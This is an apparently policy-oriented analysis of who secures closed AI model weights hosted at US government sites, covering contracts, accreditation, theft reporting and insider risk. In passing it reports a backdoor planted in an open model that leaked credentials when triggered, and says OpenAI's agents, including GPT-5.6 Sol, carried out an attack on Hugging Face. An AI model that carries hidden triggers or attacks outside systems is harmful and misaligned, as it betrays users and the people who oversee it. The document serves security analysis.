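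The shared responsibility model for cloud security assumes that there are two parties and that the customer owns whatever needs protecting. Neither assumption holds when a closed AI model runs in a government cloud region. The developer owns the weights, the cloud company has custody of them, and the agency only sends requests. The developer would lose the most from a leak, but it may have no contract with the agency. If the agency's contract requires the cloud company to encrypt its disks, for example, the developer normally cannot sue to enforce that requirement because it did not sign the contract.

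Security tasks tend to pass to whoever holds the model weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn organisations running open-weight models that they may have to supply the safety and security controls themselves. A site that hosts a closed model is in much the same position, except that the developer can negotiate to keep some of the tasks.

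### Eight duties applied to weights

The table shows how the developer, host and customer divide security duties for a closed model at a US government site. The third column covers only public rules and terms, because developers and cloud companies do not usually publish their hosting contracts.

| Duty | Who can perform it | Who has to perform it | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the stored weights | The host | The host, under government rules for systems that hold government data | Very little, but the host can usually decrypt what it has encrypted |
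| Keep the keys | Developer, host or customer | Whoever the contract names | Without a clause, the host tends to keep them by default |
| Patch the system | The host, for the operating system; the developer, for the model | The host, for its own systems; the developer, if its contract includes updates | The developer can write a fix that it cannot install |
| Vet administrators | The government and the administrators' employer | The government, for anyone who needs a security clearance | The developer bears part of the risk but has no say |
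| Keep logs | The host or the customer | Whoever operates the accredited system | No general rule gives the developer access |
| Detect theft | The host or customer on site; the developer, if a copy turns up elsewhere | The operator, for intrusions in general | No general rule requires anyone to watch the weights file |
| Notify the others | Whoever discovers the theft | Contractors, which have to report many incidents to the government | No general rule requires anyone to tell the developer |
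| Destroy the copies at contract end | Whoever controls the storage | Whoever the licence names | The developer may be unable to check |

Government rules require encryption mainly to protect the government's own data, and the weights benefit because they sit on the same disks. Who should hold the encryption key is harder to settle. If the developer keeps the key in its own offices, an air-gapped machine cannot fetch it after a restart, so someone has to bring the key or keep a copy on site. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that would tie weights to approved hardware. The standard is at an early stage, and OPAQUE's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

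Patching requires all three parties to cooperate. If a flaw in the inference software lets a specially written request take over the server, the developer may be the only company able to write the fix, but the host has to install it and the customer has to accept the interruption. The host can check an update's hash, but a match does not show what training has put into the weights. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in an open model from Alibaba. When triggered, the model disclosed the credentials of the project it was working on. The developer therefore has to remain responsible for the contents of an update, even at a site it never enters.

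Logs help to detect theft of the weights only if someone knows what to look for. The inference software reads the whole weights file each time it starts, so an alarm triggered by full reads would also go off at every normal restart. To tell a restart from a copy, the host would have to record which program read the file and where the data went. The developer's best chance of detecting a theft comes later. If it finds an unfamiliar service online, it can send prompts to which its own model gives distinctive answers and check whether the service's answers match.

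The Defense Department's move away from Anthropic in 2026, reported by Vincent, made the duty to destroy copies a practical matter. Switching suppliers does not delete the old model, and neither the department nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly what happened to any copies of Claude's weights on classified systems. A cloud company may have held them throughout, in which case deletion would be a matter between that company and Anthropic.

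### What the released contract papers show

Some of the missing duties may be in unpublished contracts. In September 2026 The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of Defense Department contract documents, which the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents cover the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and later amendments, and many are heavily redacted.

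The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the four awards together on 14 July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is a poor guide to what the department has spent. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement at just under $2 million, probably because the department committed only that much at first. It dates OpenAI's award to June 2025, a month before the announcement, and shows that the department later extended the possible end date by a year to June 2027.

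Under all four agreements, the companies not only supply models but also brief the department on the models' performance and on likely future applications. The department may give them test datasets and briefings on its missions and on threats. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of coming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies reporting the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest. Her objection also applies to security, because a developer that wants a contract has a reason to describe a proposed host as safe enough.

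An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, covers use on classified networks and provides for OpenAI engineers to work within the military, helping government employees install and use the system. The department can send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands (the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field). These engineers could notice a security problem that OpenAI would otherwise never hear about. However, The Intercept describes their job as helping people use the system and mentions no duty to guard the weights.

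The same amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. It might set out how OpenAI monitors its model, how the department supervises OpenAI, or something else. The Google and xAI papers contain no section of that name, but this is weak evidence that their terms differ from OpenAI's, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

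Neither of The Intercept's two articles on the papers describes a clause about custody of the weights, ownership of retrained versions or notice of a theft. Such clauses could still exist among the hundreds of pages or under the redactions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs and updates its own safety stack (the classifiers, monitoring and filters around a model) and has security-cleared staff involved. It also says OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. It does not specify who holds the weights or their keys, who owns retrained versions, who would report a theft or who would delete the copies after termination.

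### The disputed text on refusals

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes a version of OpenAI's contract with the government, numbered P00003. That version requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed on an expanded P00003 on 6 February 2026.

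OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the department proposed this phrase in an early draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a spokesperson for the department, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The Intercept replies that it requested only final, signed contracts and that none of the papers is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The lawyer promised to send the correct one but gave no firm date.

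OpenAI concedes in its explanation that the department asked for a model that would rarely refuse. Whether OpenAI ever agreed will remain uncertain until the department releases the signed P00003. Evans's denial covers every version of the contract, but Bliss's statement would be true even if a superseded contract had contained the phrase. The text under the same heading in the 27 February amendment is redacted. The Intercept discloses in its article that it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024.

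The dispute matters for security because a model trained to refuse less would be more dangerous if stolen. OpenAI said in February that it was not giving the department models with the "guardrails off".

### Default rights in the weights

All four awards were prototype other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence, a trade publication, describes these as binding agreements that fund research and prototypes under fewer regulations than traditional contracts. The department uses them to attract companies that do not normally work for the military. Such agreements are also exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website, according to Poulson's article on OpenAI's work for US Cyber Command. In July 2026, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the department had given "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics" about its classified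 AI deals.

Standard rules cover many of the points that an ordinary defence contract leaves open. For commercial software, the department normally accepts the licence that the company offers to the public, if it complies with federal law and meets the department's needs. That rule does not help much with a closed model, because the public can buy access but not a copy of the weights. It is also unclear whether weights count as software, since the defence rules define software largely in terms of programs and code and treat databases separately.

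When a company develops software specially for the department, the government's rights depend on who paid. If the company paid for everything, the government gets restricted rights, which limit copying and disclosure. If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights, which let it use the software for any purpose and give it to anyone. If both paid, the government can usually share the software with other contractors for government work, and its rights become unlimited after five years. A developer that retrains its model with government money therefore has good reason to settle the rights in advance.

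Other transaction agreements do not automatically include these rules, so the parties write their own, often starting from a template. *SBIR Sample OT for Prototypes* (2023), a template from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has separate articles on data rights, the disposition of property and the protection of defence information. In another template, *Agreement Number HR0011-XX-3-XXXX*, "property" means tangible property. If a contract for weights used that definition, its rules on returning property would cover the drives that hold the weights but not the weights themselves. The same template defines "technology" to include software and trade secrets developed under the agreement. That definition would exclude a model trained beforehand but might include a version retrained during the project.

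The Energy Department, which owns Los Alamos, also leaves intellectual property rights to individual deals. Its *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a*, which covers the Genesis Mission programme to use AI in science, leaves their allocation to a separate project agreement, so two developers in the programme could have different rights in the models they bring.

### Reporting a theft

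Under the standard defence clause on cyber incidents, a contractor must report an incident to the Defense Department within 72 hours of discovering it. The duty applies when the incident affects sensitive unclassified defence information or the contractor's system that holds it. The contractor must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. Cleared contractors have separate duties to report espionage and breaches of classified systems.

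These rules are designed to protect the government. A developer's weights do not become defence information just because they run on a military system. If they are stolen from a contractor's server, the contractor may have to report the theft to the department only because the server also holds the department's data. The standard clause allows the department to share information with others whose missions the incident may affect, but does not require it to tell the developer.

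State law can require the developer to report as well. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to tell the state if weights are stolen or accessed without authorisation, but only if this results in death or injury. The reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so the state gets no early warning if the host does not tell the developer.

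### What the developer can recover

If the government loses the weights, the developer's simplest claim is for breach of contract. The US Court of Federal Claims hears such cases and can award money, but it cannot make the weights secret again. The developer would have to identify a promise that the agency broke. A duty of good faith might help if the agency concealed the theft. One DARPA template, *Agreement No. HR0011-XX-9-XXXX*, expressly includes such a duty.

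Claims outside the contract are harder to win. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it uses or discloses one. That principle fits a deliberate decision to give weights to another contractor better than a theft by a hacker. The developer could also sue for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the act protects the government from liability for many decisions that involve policy judgement. The government would probably argue that its choice of security measures was one of them.

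Federal trade secret law lets an owner sue the thief and anyone who knowingly uses the stolen secret, but it exempts lawful government activity. It protects only owners who took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, so a developer that delivered weights without a confidentiality clause could weaken its case against any defendant. A separate criminal law punishes federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority, but companies cannot sue for damages under it.

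The developer may recover more of its losses from a private host, if the two have a contract. Cloud contracts commonly cap liability, often at about a year's fees. That cap could be a small fraction of what the developer spent on training, so the developer could bear most of the loss itself unless it negotiates a higher one.

### Training on classified data

Ownership becomes harder to separate once a customer's secrets affect the weights. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relayed an MIT Technology Review report that cited an unnamed US defence official. According to the report, the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models. Until then, models had used classified documents to answer questions but had not been trained on them.

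Under the plan, a copy of the model would be retrained on classified data in an accredited data centre. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The department intended to test the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The Decoder does not report who would own or keep the retrained weights, or whether any classified training had begun.

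Training of this kind would go further than the 2025 agreements seem to have required. Calibre Defence reported that Anthropic would adapt its prototypes with Defense Department data but did not say the data would be classified. If it were, the department might refuse to return the retrained weights, even though they came largely from the developer's work. Retraining o3 at Los Alamos would raise the same problem.

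One technical method would keep the two contributions apart. Instead of changing the original weights, the developer can freeze them and train a small additional file, called an adapter. For one table of weights W, a common method called low-rank adaptation uses

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much smaller tables and W′ is the adapted version. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows deep, the two contain 320,000 numbers between them, or 0.32% as many. Only B and A learn from the classified data. The department could keep the adapter and delete the developer's original weights when the contract ended.

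Adapters can be less effective than full retraining when a model has to learn a lot of new material. An adapter is also of little use without the model it was made for, so the department would have a reason to keep the original weights too. Those weights would remain on classified storage, where the rules on media described at Los Alamos apply. Because the department would have custody of both files after training, the parties would have to agree beforehand on who could keep each one.

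### A leak from a host site

Suppose a developer licenses a closed model to a defence agency. The agency owns an air-gapped cluster, and an integrator's engineers administer it. The licence forbids copying and requires deletion when the contract ends, but it does not mention theft. An engineer copies 1 TB of weights to a portable drive, which takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, and carries the drive out of the building.

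Three weeks later, an agency analyst notices in the logs that someone connected an unapproved drive. The agency was looking for leaks of its own secrets, and no rule required it to monitor the weights. If the engineer had used an approved maintenance drive, the analyst might have seen nothing unusual.

At this stage the agency may not know what was taken or who took it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that after a November 2026 breach of an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, officials did not say who was responsible or whether the intruders had taken data. Investigators of the hypothetical leak could not rule out an outside attack just because the network was classified. The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that government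 tests with Anthropic's model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems. Senator Mark Warner went further and said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency, which declined to comment.

The rules for cleared contractors require the integrator to tell the government about its engineer. The 72-hour clause may not apply, because the cluster belongs to the agency. Whether or not it applies, the reports go to the government, whose investigators may want to keep the theft secret while they look for the drive. The details may also be classified because they reveal a weakness in a classified network.

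The developer still does not know about the theft, and nobody has a clear duty to tell it. One of its engineers at the site might have a clearance and hear about the theft, but could commit a crime by passing classified details to uncleared colleagues. Until the developer's security team is told, it cannot search for the stolen copy or warn other sites that host the same model, some of which may use the same integrator. The agency may not know which other sites host the model. A contract could address much of this by naming a cleared contact at the developer and setting a deadline for notice.

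Months later the developer recognises its model running behind a foreign website. It can sue the engineer, who could not pay for the loss and may have left the country. It has no contract with the integrator, so it would have to persuade a court that the integrator owed it a duty of care. It can also sue the agency, arguing that the licence's ban on copying covered the engineer's act. The agency would answer that it had promised not to make copies itself and had never guaranteed against theft.

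Liability to outside victims is even less certain. If a buyer of the stolen copy uses it to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could try to sue the developer, the integrator or the agency. Each could blame the other two and the attacker. No US court appears to have decided who is liable for harm done with stolen model weights.

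## What government accreditation checks and what it leaves out

US agencies normally may not run a computer system until a responsible official has formally accepted its risks, so most government machines that hold a model will have gone through some version of this accreditation process. If the model's weights leaked, the agency could cite the accreditation as evidence that it had taken proper care. However, the official is mainly concerned with the government's own data and work. Many measures that protect these also protect the developer's weights, but some measures RAND recommends for weights have no equivalent in the process.

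### The steps of an authorisation

Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a chatbot to summarise its case files. It follows the Risk Management Framework, a procedure published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The agency first categorises the data. It rates as low, moderate or high the harm that would follow if outsiders read the files (a loss of confidentiality), if someone altered them (integrity) or if staff could not get at them (availability). The result is the system's security category, SC:

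SC = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

Staff could wait a day for a summary, but leaked medical details could do serious harm. Civilian agencies then use the highest of the three ratings for the whole system, so this one counts as Moderate.

Next the agency chooses controls, which are security measures such as encrypting stored data. NIST SP 800-53 lists more than 1,000 controls and enhancements to them. NIST also publishes a baseline set for each rating, which the agency can add to or adjust.

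The company that provides the chatbot puts the controls in place and documents them. An independent assessor reads the documents, interviews staff, tests the system and reports any weaknesses. A senior official at the agency, called the authorising official, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and, if so, issues an authorisation to operate (ATO). The official can approve a system with known weaknesses if there is a plan to fix them by set dates, or can decide that a weakness is not worth fixing.

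The provider keeps scanning and patching the system after approval, and the agency keeps reviewing the results. Other agencies can reuse the assessor's evidence, but each makes its own decision about its own system.

### FedRAMP and its reform

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) organises this reuse for cloud services by reviewing a service once and issuing a certification that any agency can use. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms* stresses that FedRAMP never issues an ATO and that the agency must do so.

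FedRAMP now has two types of certification. Under the older one, Rev5, a provider describes in writing how it meets a long list of NIST controls, 323 of them at Moderate. Under the newer one, 20x, the provider shows that it meets a shorter list of Key Security Indicators, using automated evidence where it can. One indicator is that users log in with multifactor authentication that is hard to phish. An automated check can run every day, while a written description may be out of date within weeks, but the check covers only what someone has decided to measure.

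FedRAMP launched 20x in 2025 and opened it to providers generally in June 2026, when it published its Consolidated Rules, according to *Propelling Change* (FedRAMP, 2026). The rules replace the labels Low, Moderate and High with Classes A to D. Class C corresponds to Moderate and Class D to High, and 20x was still awaiting a pilot for Class D. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, but existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

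Certified providers will have to report every quarter and give notice of significant changes. They will also have to report some security incidents within as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). To count, an incident has to relate to federal customer data. FedRAMP (2026) defines the "affected parties" in an incident as federal bodies, which leaves out a developer whose model runs on another company's certified cloud.

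### GPT-5.6 under an existing certification

In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritizing conversational AI services for federal workers, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first on its list (FedRAMP, 2025). To qualify, a service needed features such as single sign-on, and either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. Only one criterion concerned the inside of a model. It protected the customer by requiring that anything a model learned from an agency's data stay in the agency's environment unless the agency agreed otherwise.

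On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform had received FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorisation. The FedRAMP listing linked from the announcement gives a certification date of 9 January. That may be the date of an earlier, lower-level certification, since OpenAI had been aiming for Low first, according to FedRAMP's priority list. The listing showed one agency authorisation.

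The certification covers a service that OpenAI operates itself. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, agencies send requests to a dedicated government address, and some features of the commercial product are missing. For instance, web search uses stored copies of pages instead of the live web. Agencies do not receive the weights, so this is the usual hosted arrangement with extra restrictions. An older product, ChatGPT Gov, is software that an agency installs in its own Microsoft cloud account, but it includes only the user interface.

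OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to the public on 9 July 2026. Federal customers got access a day later under the existing certification, a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW (*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). The Department of Health and Human Services received several of the models for all its staff in late July. A person familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that certifications apply to the service offering, in this case ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform. Neither product's name or listing had changed, so the new models needed no certification of their own.

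Whether a new model needs a new assessment depends on how the provider classifies the change. The table follows FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026).

| Type of change | Example | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary patching | Nothing beyond its normal work |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing customer data to new services | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
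| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects customer data in a new way, such as training on it | Notify agencies 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards |
| Change of class | Moving the whole service from Class C to Class D | Undergo a new assessment |

GPT-5.6 seems to fit the adaptive example closely, though OpenAI has not said publicly how it classified the models. If OpenAI classified them as adaptive and finished the change on 10 July, it had until 24 July to give notice. By then, GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out between 11 and 13 July.

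The older procedure was much slower. According to FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, adding a model was also an adaptive change under that procedure, but the authorising official had to approve the request and a test plan before the provider could go ahead, and an assessor tested the result afterwards. FedRAMP began replacing requests with notices in early 2026. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) argues that needing permission had been one of the main reasons companies built separate government versions of their services.

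The new approach makes sense for protecting data. If the new model runs on the same servers, behind the same accounts and encryption, outsiders are no more likely to gain access to an agency's files than before. Agencies also get improvements quickly. In an emergency, the provider can make even a transformative change before notifying agencies, so it could withdraw a dangerous model immediately.

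But a new model can be much more capable than the last one, and the adaptive example applies regardless of capability. A model that is better at finding software flaws might count as an adaptive change even if an agency would want to test it before staff use it. Agencies can impose their own conditions, but they cannot always keep the version they tested, because OpenAI does not offer legacy models in its FedRAMP service.

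The certification also covers little of how OpenAI develops its models. The Hugging Face attack began in a testing environment, which would fall outside the certification unless it could affect federal data. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, addressed this at a conference on 23 July, saying of companies that approach security in that way, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". His warning went further than FedRAMP's assessment rules.

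### Impact Levels and the missing IL7

The Defense Department adds its own requirements for cloud services. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, sets them out in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The January 2025 edition defines four Impact Levels:

- IL2 is for unclassified information that needs no special controls.
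- IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records.
- IL5 is for controlled unclassified information and for unclassified national security systems.
- IL6 is for classified information up to Secret.

The numbers have gaps because DISA dropped levels 1 and 3 from an earlier set of six, as FedScoop reported in *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

DISA adds its own controls to FedRAMP's and, if satisfied, grants a provisional authorisation that allows a company to host the Defense Department's work. An official in the military organisation that wants to use the service must also approve it. National security systems also follow an instruction, CNSSI 1253, which keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate instead of applying the highest to everything. For NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the military's unclassified network,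 the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ* describes independent assessments against this instruction, the NIST controls and several DISA guides. These are mostly standards for computer systems in general.

The War Department announced in May 2026 that eight companies would deploy their AI at IL6 and IL7, but it did not define IL7. DISA's January 2025 guide and its companion, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025), both stop at IL6 and leave work above Secret to other policies. An early edition of the guide had a section called "Beyond Level 6", but DISA removed it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

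Defence officials nevertheless use the term "IL7" as if its meaning were settled. Andrew Mapes, then the acting deputy chief digital and AI officer, told Federal News Network that the department wanted to modernise GenAI.mil "not just at IL5, but IL6 and IL7". IL7 is probably shorthand for Top Secret systems, perhaps including those that hold compartmented intelligence. A later or restricted edition of the guide may define it. But a developer told that its weights will be in an IL7 environment cannot find out which controls apply there from the 2025 guides.

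### Intelligence systems and secure rooms

US intelligence agencies have their own rules for computer systems under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which uses the same NIST framework, but each agency appoints its own authorising officials. A separate directive, 705, covers SCIFs, the sealed rooms for intelligence work, which visitors enter without their phones. An official inspects the walls, doors, locks, alarms and soundproofing, and decides whether the room needs shielding against signals that equipment gives off.

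A computer in a SCIF needs at least two approvals, one for the room and one for the system. CoreWeave and Leidos will need both if they go ahead with their plan to install AI hardware in SCIFs. Approval of the room makes it harder for an outsider to reach the machine or listen in, but it does not determine which logged-in administrators may copy a weights file.

Other sites have additional rules. A contractor that holds classified material on its own premises follows the National Industrial Security Program. The Energy Department authorises its own systems, so Venado at Los Alamos does not need an Impact Level to run o3. FedRAMP would not apply to such a delivery either. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) excludes software that a provider delivers for installation on an agency's systems, unless the two share responsibility for running it. When software is excluded, the agency has to cover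 the model in its own authorisation.

### Whether the weights are in scope

FedRAMP requires cloud service providers to include every resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. FedRAMP's early draft of the rule proposed excluding everything else.

Accreditation probably covers the working copy of a model's weights, because the weights sit in the same memory as the agency's text and anyone who altered them could change the answers staff receive. But a spare copy on a development server with no connection to the government service could fall outside its scope. A thief could take that copy without touching any federal data and then run the same model that the certified service uses.

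The rules therefore give the host a stronger reason to prevent tampering with the weights than to prevent copying. A tampered model could give a military planner false information, while a copied one still works normally for the agency. RAND's scale, by contrast, covers only theft. Copying would matter more to the government if an agency had retrained the model on classified documents, because the rules would then treat a theft as a loss of government data.

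An agency could also decide to protect ordinary weights for their own sake. NIST's categories of information include proprietary information, so the agency could list the weights as such and rate the impact of their theft as high. The authorising official would then have to consider the risk of theft explicitly. A developer could ask for this in its contract.

### Government controls beside RAND's measures

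The table compares some of RAND's measures for SL3 to SL5 with common government requirements. Individual sites may do more.

| RAND's measure | Closest government requirement | How far it protects the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A few central copies (SL3) | Keep an inventory of equipment and software | Weakly; rules on backups can add copies |
| No direct reading, even by authorised staff (SL3) | Give each account only the access it needs | Partly; administrators may still be able to read everything |
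| Monitoring of requests for attempts to break safeguards or imitate the model (SL3) | Log and review users' activity | Partly; reviewers may look only for threats to government data |
| Physically separate storage (SL4) | Separate data by classification | Partly; the weights can share storage with other data at the same level |
| Limits on output built into the hardware (SL4) | Control the gateways between networks | Well where the hardware allows only incoming data; not against someone with a drive |
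| A completely isolated network (SL5) | Keep classified networks off the internet | Well against remote attackers, but many people may share the network |
| Nobody works on the system alone (SL5) | An optional control that requires two people's approval | Only if the agency selects it |

Backups are the clearest conflict between accreditation requirements and the security of the weights. NIST's baselines require backups at every rating, and a second storage site from Moderate upwards, so that the agency can keep working after a fire or a failed disk. For the developer, however, every backup of the weights is another copy that could be stolen. The agency could leave the weights out of its backups and get a new copy from the developer if the original failed. Someone has to propose this, though, and an air-gapped site might wait days for the replacement.

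A classified network can also be less isolated than RAND envisioned for SL5. DISA's guide shows IL6 cloud services connected to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information. SIPRNet is separate from the internet but has users across the military. RAND's network would be much smaller, and few people and machines could reach the weights.

NIST's catalogue already contains several of the missing measures, including a control that requires two people to approve a sensitive action and another that prevents data from leaving a network without permission. NIST's standard baselines include neither, but agencies can add them. An agency that wanted to approach SL4 or SL5 would therefore not need a new type of accreditation, though it would have to add controls that it might not need for its own data.

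### Where classified sites do better

Classified facilities have security advantages over ordinary commercial data centres. Staff need clearances, the building has guards and alarms, and remote attackers have no direct route in from the internet. Commercial developers could copy some of this but would struggle with the isolation. RAND assumed that frontier models usually have to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A laboratory with a few thousand users on one closed network does not need to put its model online.

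A government site may also need fewer people who can open the weights than a developer does. A developer's researchers change models, test them and build new versions, while users at a site that just runs a finished model need only its answers. RAND pointed out that most uses of a model do not require free access to the whole file. A small group of engineers could install the weights and then lock the file behind an interface.

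With these advantages, a good classified site would plausibly stop many attacks that succeed against companies. But they do not show that the site meets any level on RAND's scale, because accreditation does not check for this kind of locked interface or any other protection specific to model weights. The government also found flaws in classified networks when it tested them with Anthropic's Mythos model.

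### Who accepts the risk

The authorising official accepts risk on the government's behalf. NIST's definition of risk includes harm to "other organizations" and to the nation as well as to the agency, so an official could take a developer's losses into account. But the official answers to the agency and works within its budget, and the developer normally has no part in the decision.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an extra control costs c a year and lowers the annual chance of theft by Δp. A theft would cost the government G and the developer D. An official who counts only the government's losses will pay for the control if

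Δp × G > c

while it would be worth paying for overall if

Δp × (G + D) > c

Say the control costs $2 million and lowers the annual chance of theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the government $50 million and the developer $1 billion, the control saves the government an average of $500,000 a year, and the government and developer together $10.5 million. The official would reasonably turn it down, although the developer would have paid for it. These figures are invented, and a theft that helped a hostile state could cost the government far more than $50 million, in which case the official might want the control as much as the developer does.

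The developer could offer to pay, but it first has to know the weakness exists. Assessors' reports on classified systems are usually classified too, and even a cleared employee of the developer needs a reason to see them. A developer might learn that a site has an ATO without learning which weaknesses the official accepted. It could ask for a summary of the ones that affect the weights, or for a say before the official accepts any new ones.

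Reusing evidence makes this problem worse. One agency may accept a weakness because its users have little access to the system, and another may then rely on the same evidence for a more exposed system. Each official is supposed to check whether the evidence fits the new use, but this check also concerns the agency's own work.

### Official guidance on weights

Some official guidance does address weights directly. In April 2024 the National Security Agency and partners in the US and four allied countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. It recommends isolating the storage that holds the weights, using hardware protection where feasible and hardening the interfaces for accessing them. These recommendations are close to some of RAND's, but the guidance is voluntary, so a site can obtain an ATO without following it.

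The US government planned more formal standards in 2025. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July, called for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, NIST and others to write technical standards for high-security AI data centres. In August, NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, which are sets of controls from its catalogue adapted to a particular technology. An overlay could turn advice about weights into controls that assessors test, if agencies adopt it.

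Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to build it into its contracts. The act includes the weights of trained models in the technology to be protected, and theft among the risks. This could give developers some of the protection that accreditation lacks. But the framework is meant to reduce risks to the department, and its requirements would fall mainly on the companies that supply the AI. The department could set strict rules for how a developer protects its own servers without specifying how a military site must protect its copy of the weights.

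## Insider risk from administrators at the host site

Users of a model at a government site need only its answers, but the administrators who keep the machines running can gain access to the weights. The developer has to rely on the site to limit what these administrators can do.

### Who can reach the weights

A privileged administrator is someone who can read or change a system at a lower level than its ordinary users can. Several jobs at a host site give this access or something close to it.

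| Role | Normal work | Access that may extend to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| System administrator | Maintains the operating system, accounts and permissions | Files on the machine and often the memory of running programs |
| Virtualisation administrator | Runs the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones | The disks and memory of those virtual machines, from outside their operating systems |
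| Backup staff | Copy data to other storage and restore it after a failure | Complete copies of files, though perhaps only in encrypted form |
| Hardware technician | Replaces drives, memory and processors | Physical possession of parts, often without a login |
| Integrator's engineer | Installs and repairs the inference software | The weights file during installation and testing, often through an account with broad rights |
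| Data transfer agent | Moves files on and off the network with removable media | Permission to connect a drive, which most colleagues lack |

Encrypting stored files protects the weights better against technicians and backup staff than against system administrators, because the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Some newer hardware is meant to keep the weights unreadable even to administrators. A site can also separate the roles, so that nobody who can read the weights is allowed to connect a drive. At a small site, though, one person may do several of these jobs.

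An agency's checks on its main network may not cover its specialised systems. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal inquiry into the theft of the agency's hacking tools, describes "mission systems" that operational units ran outside the central IT department. The agency ran security reviews of privileged users on its main network, but not of people with similar powers on mission systems. An AI cluster that a weapons or intelligence office runs for itself could have the same gap.

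### What a security clearance examines

Administrators of classified systems need a security clearance. Since June 2017, US agencies have decided who is eligible using a single set of criteria issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent. The Department of Energy uses these criteria, so they apply at Los Alamos.

The U.S. Army's *Allegiance to the United States* lists 13 subjects for officials to consider about a candidate, including foreign influence, finances, drug use, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information and the use of computer systems. On allegiance, the candidate must be "of unquestioned allegiance to the United States". According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), officials then weigh the favourable and unfavourable evidence about the person's life and decide whether he or she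 is "an acceptable security risk".

Much of this vetting also helps the developer. An engineer with large debts might be as tempted to sell weights as to sell state secrets. But investigators are looking for risks to the government, so an integrator's engineer whose employer competes with the developer could satisfy all 13 guidelines. Gekker and colleagues include personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities among the areas where government and industry should work together.

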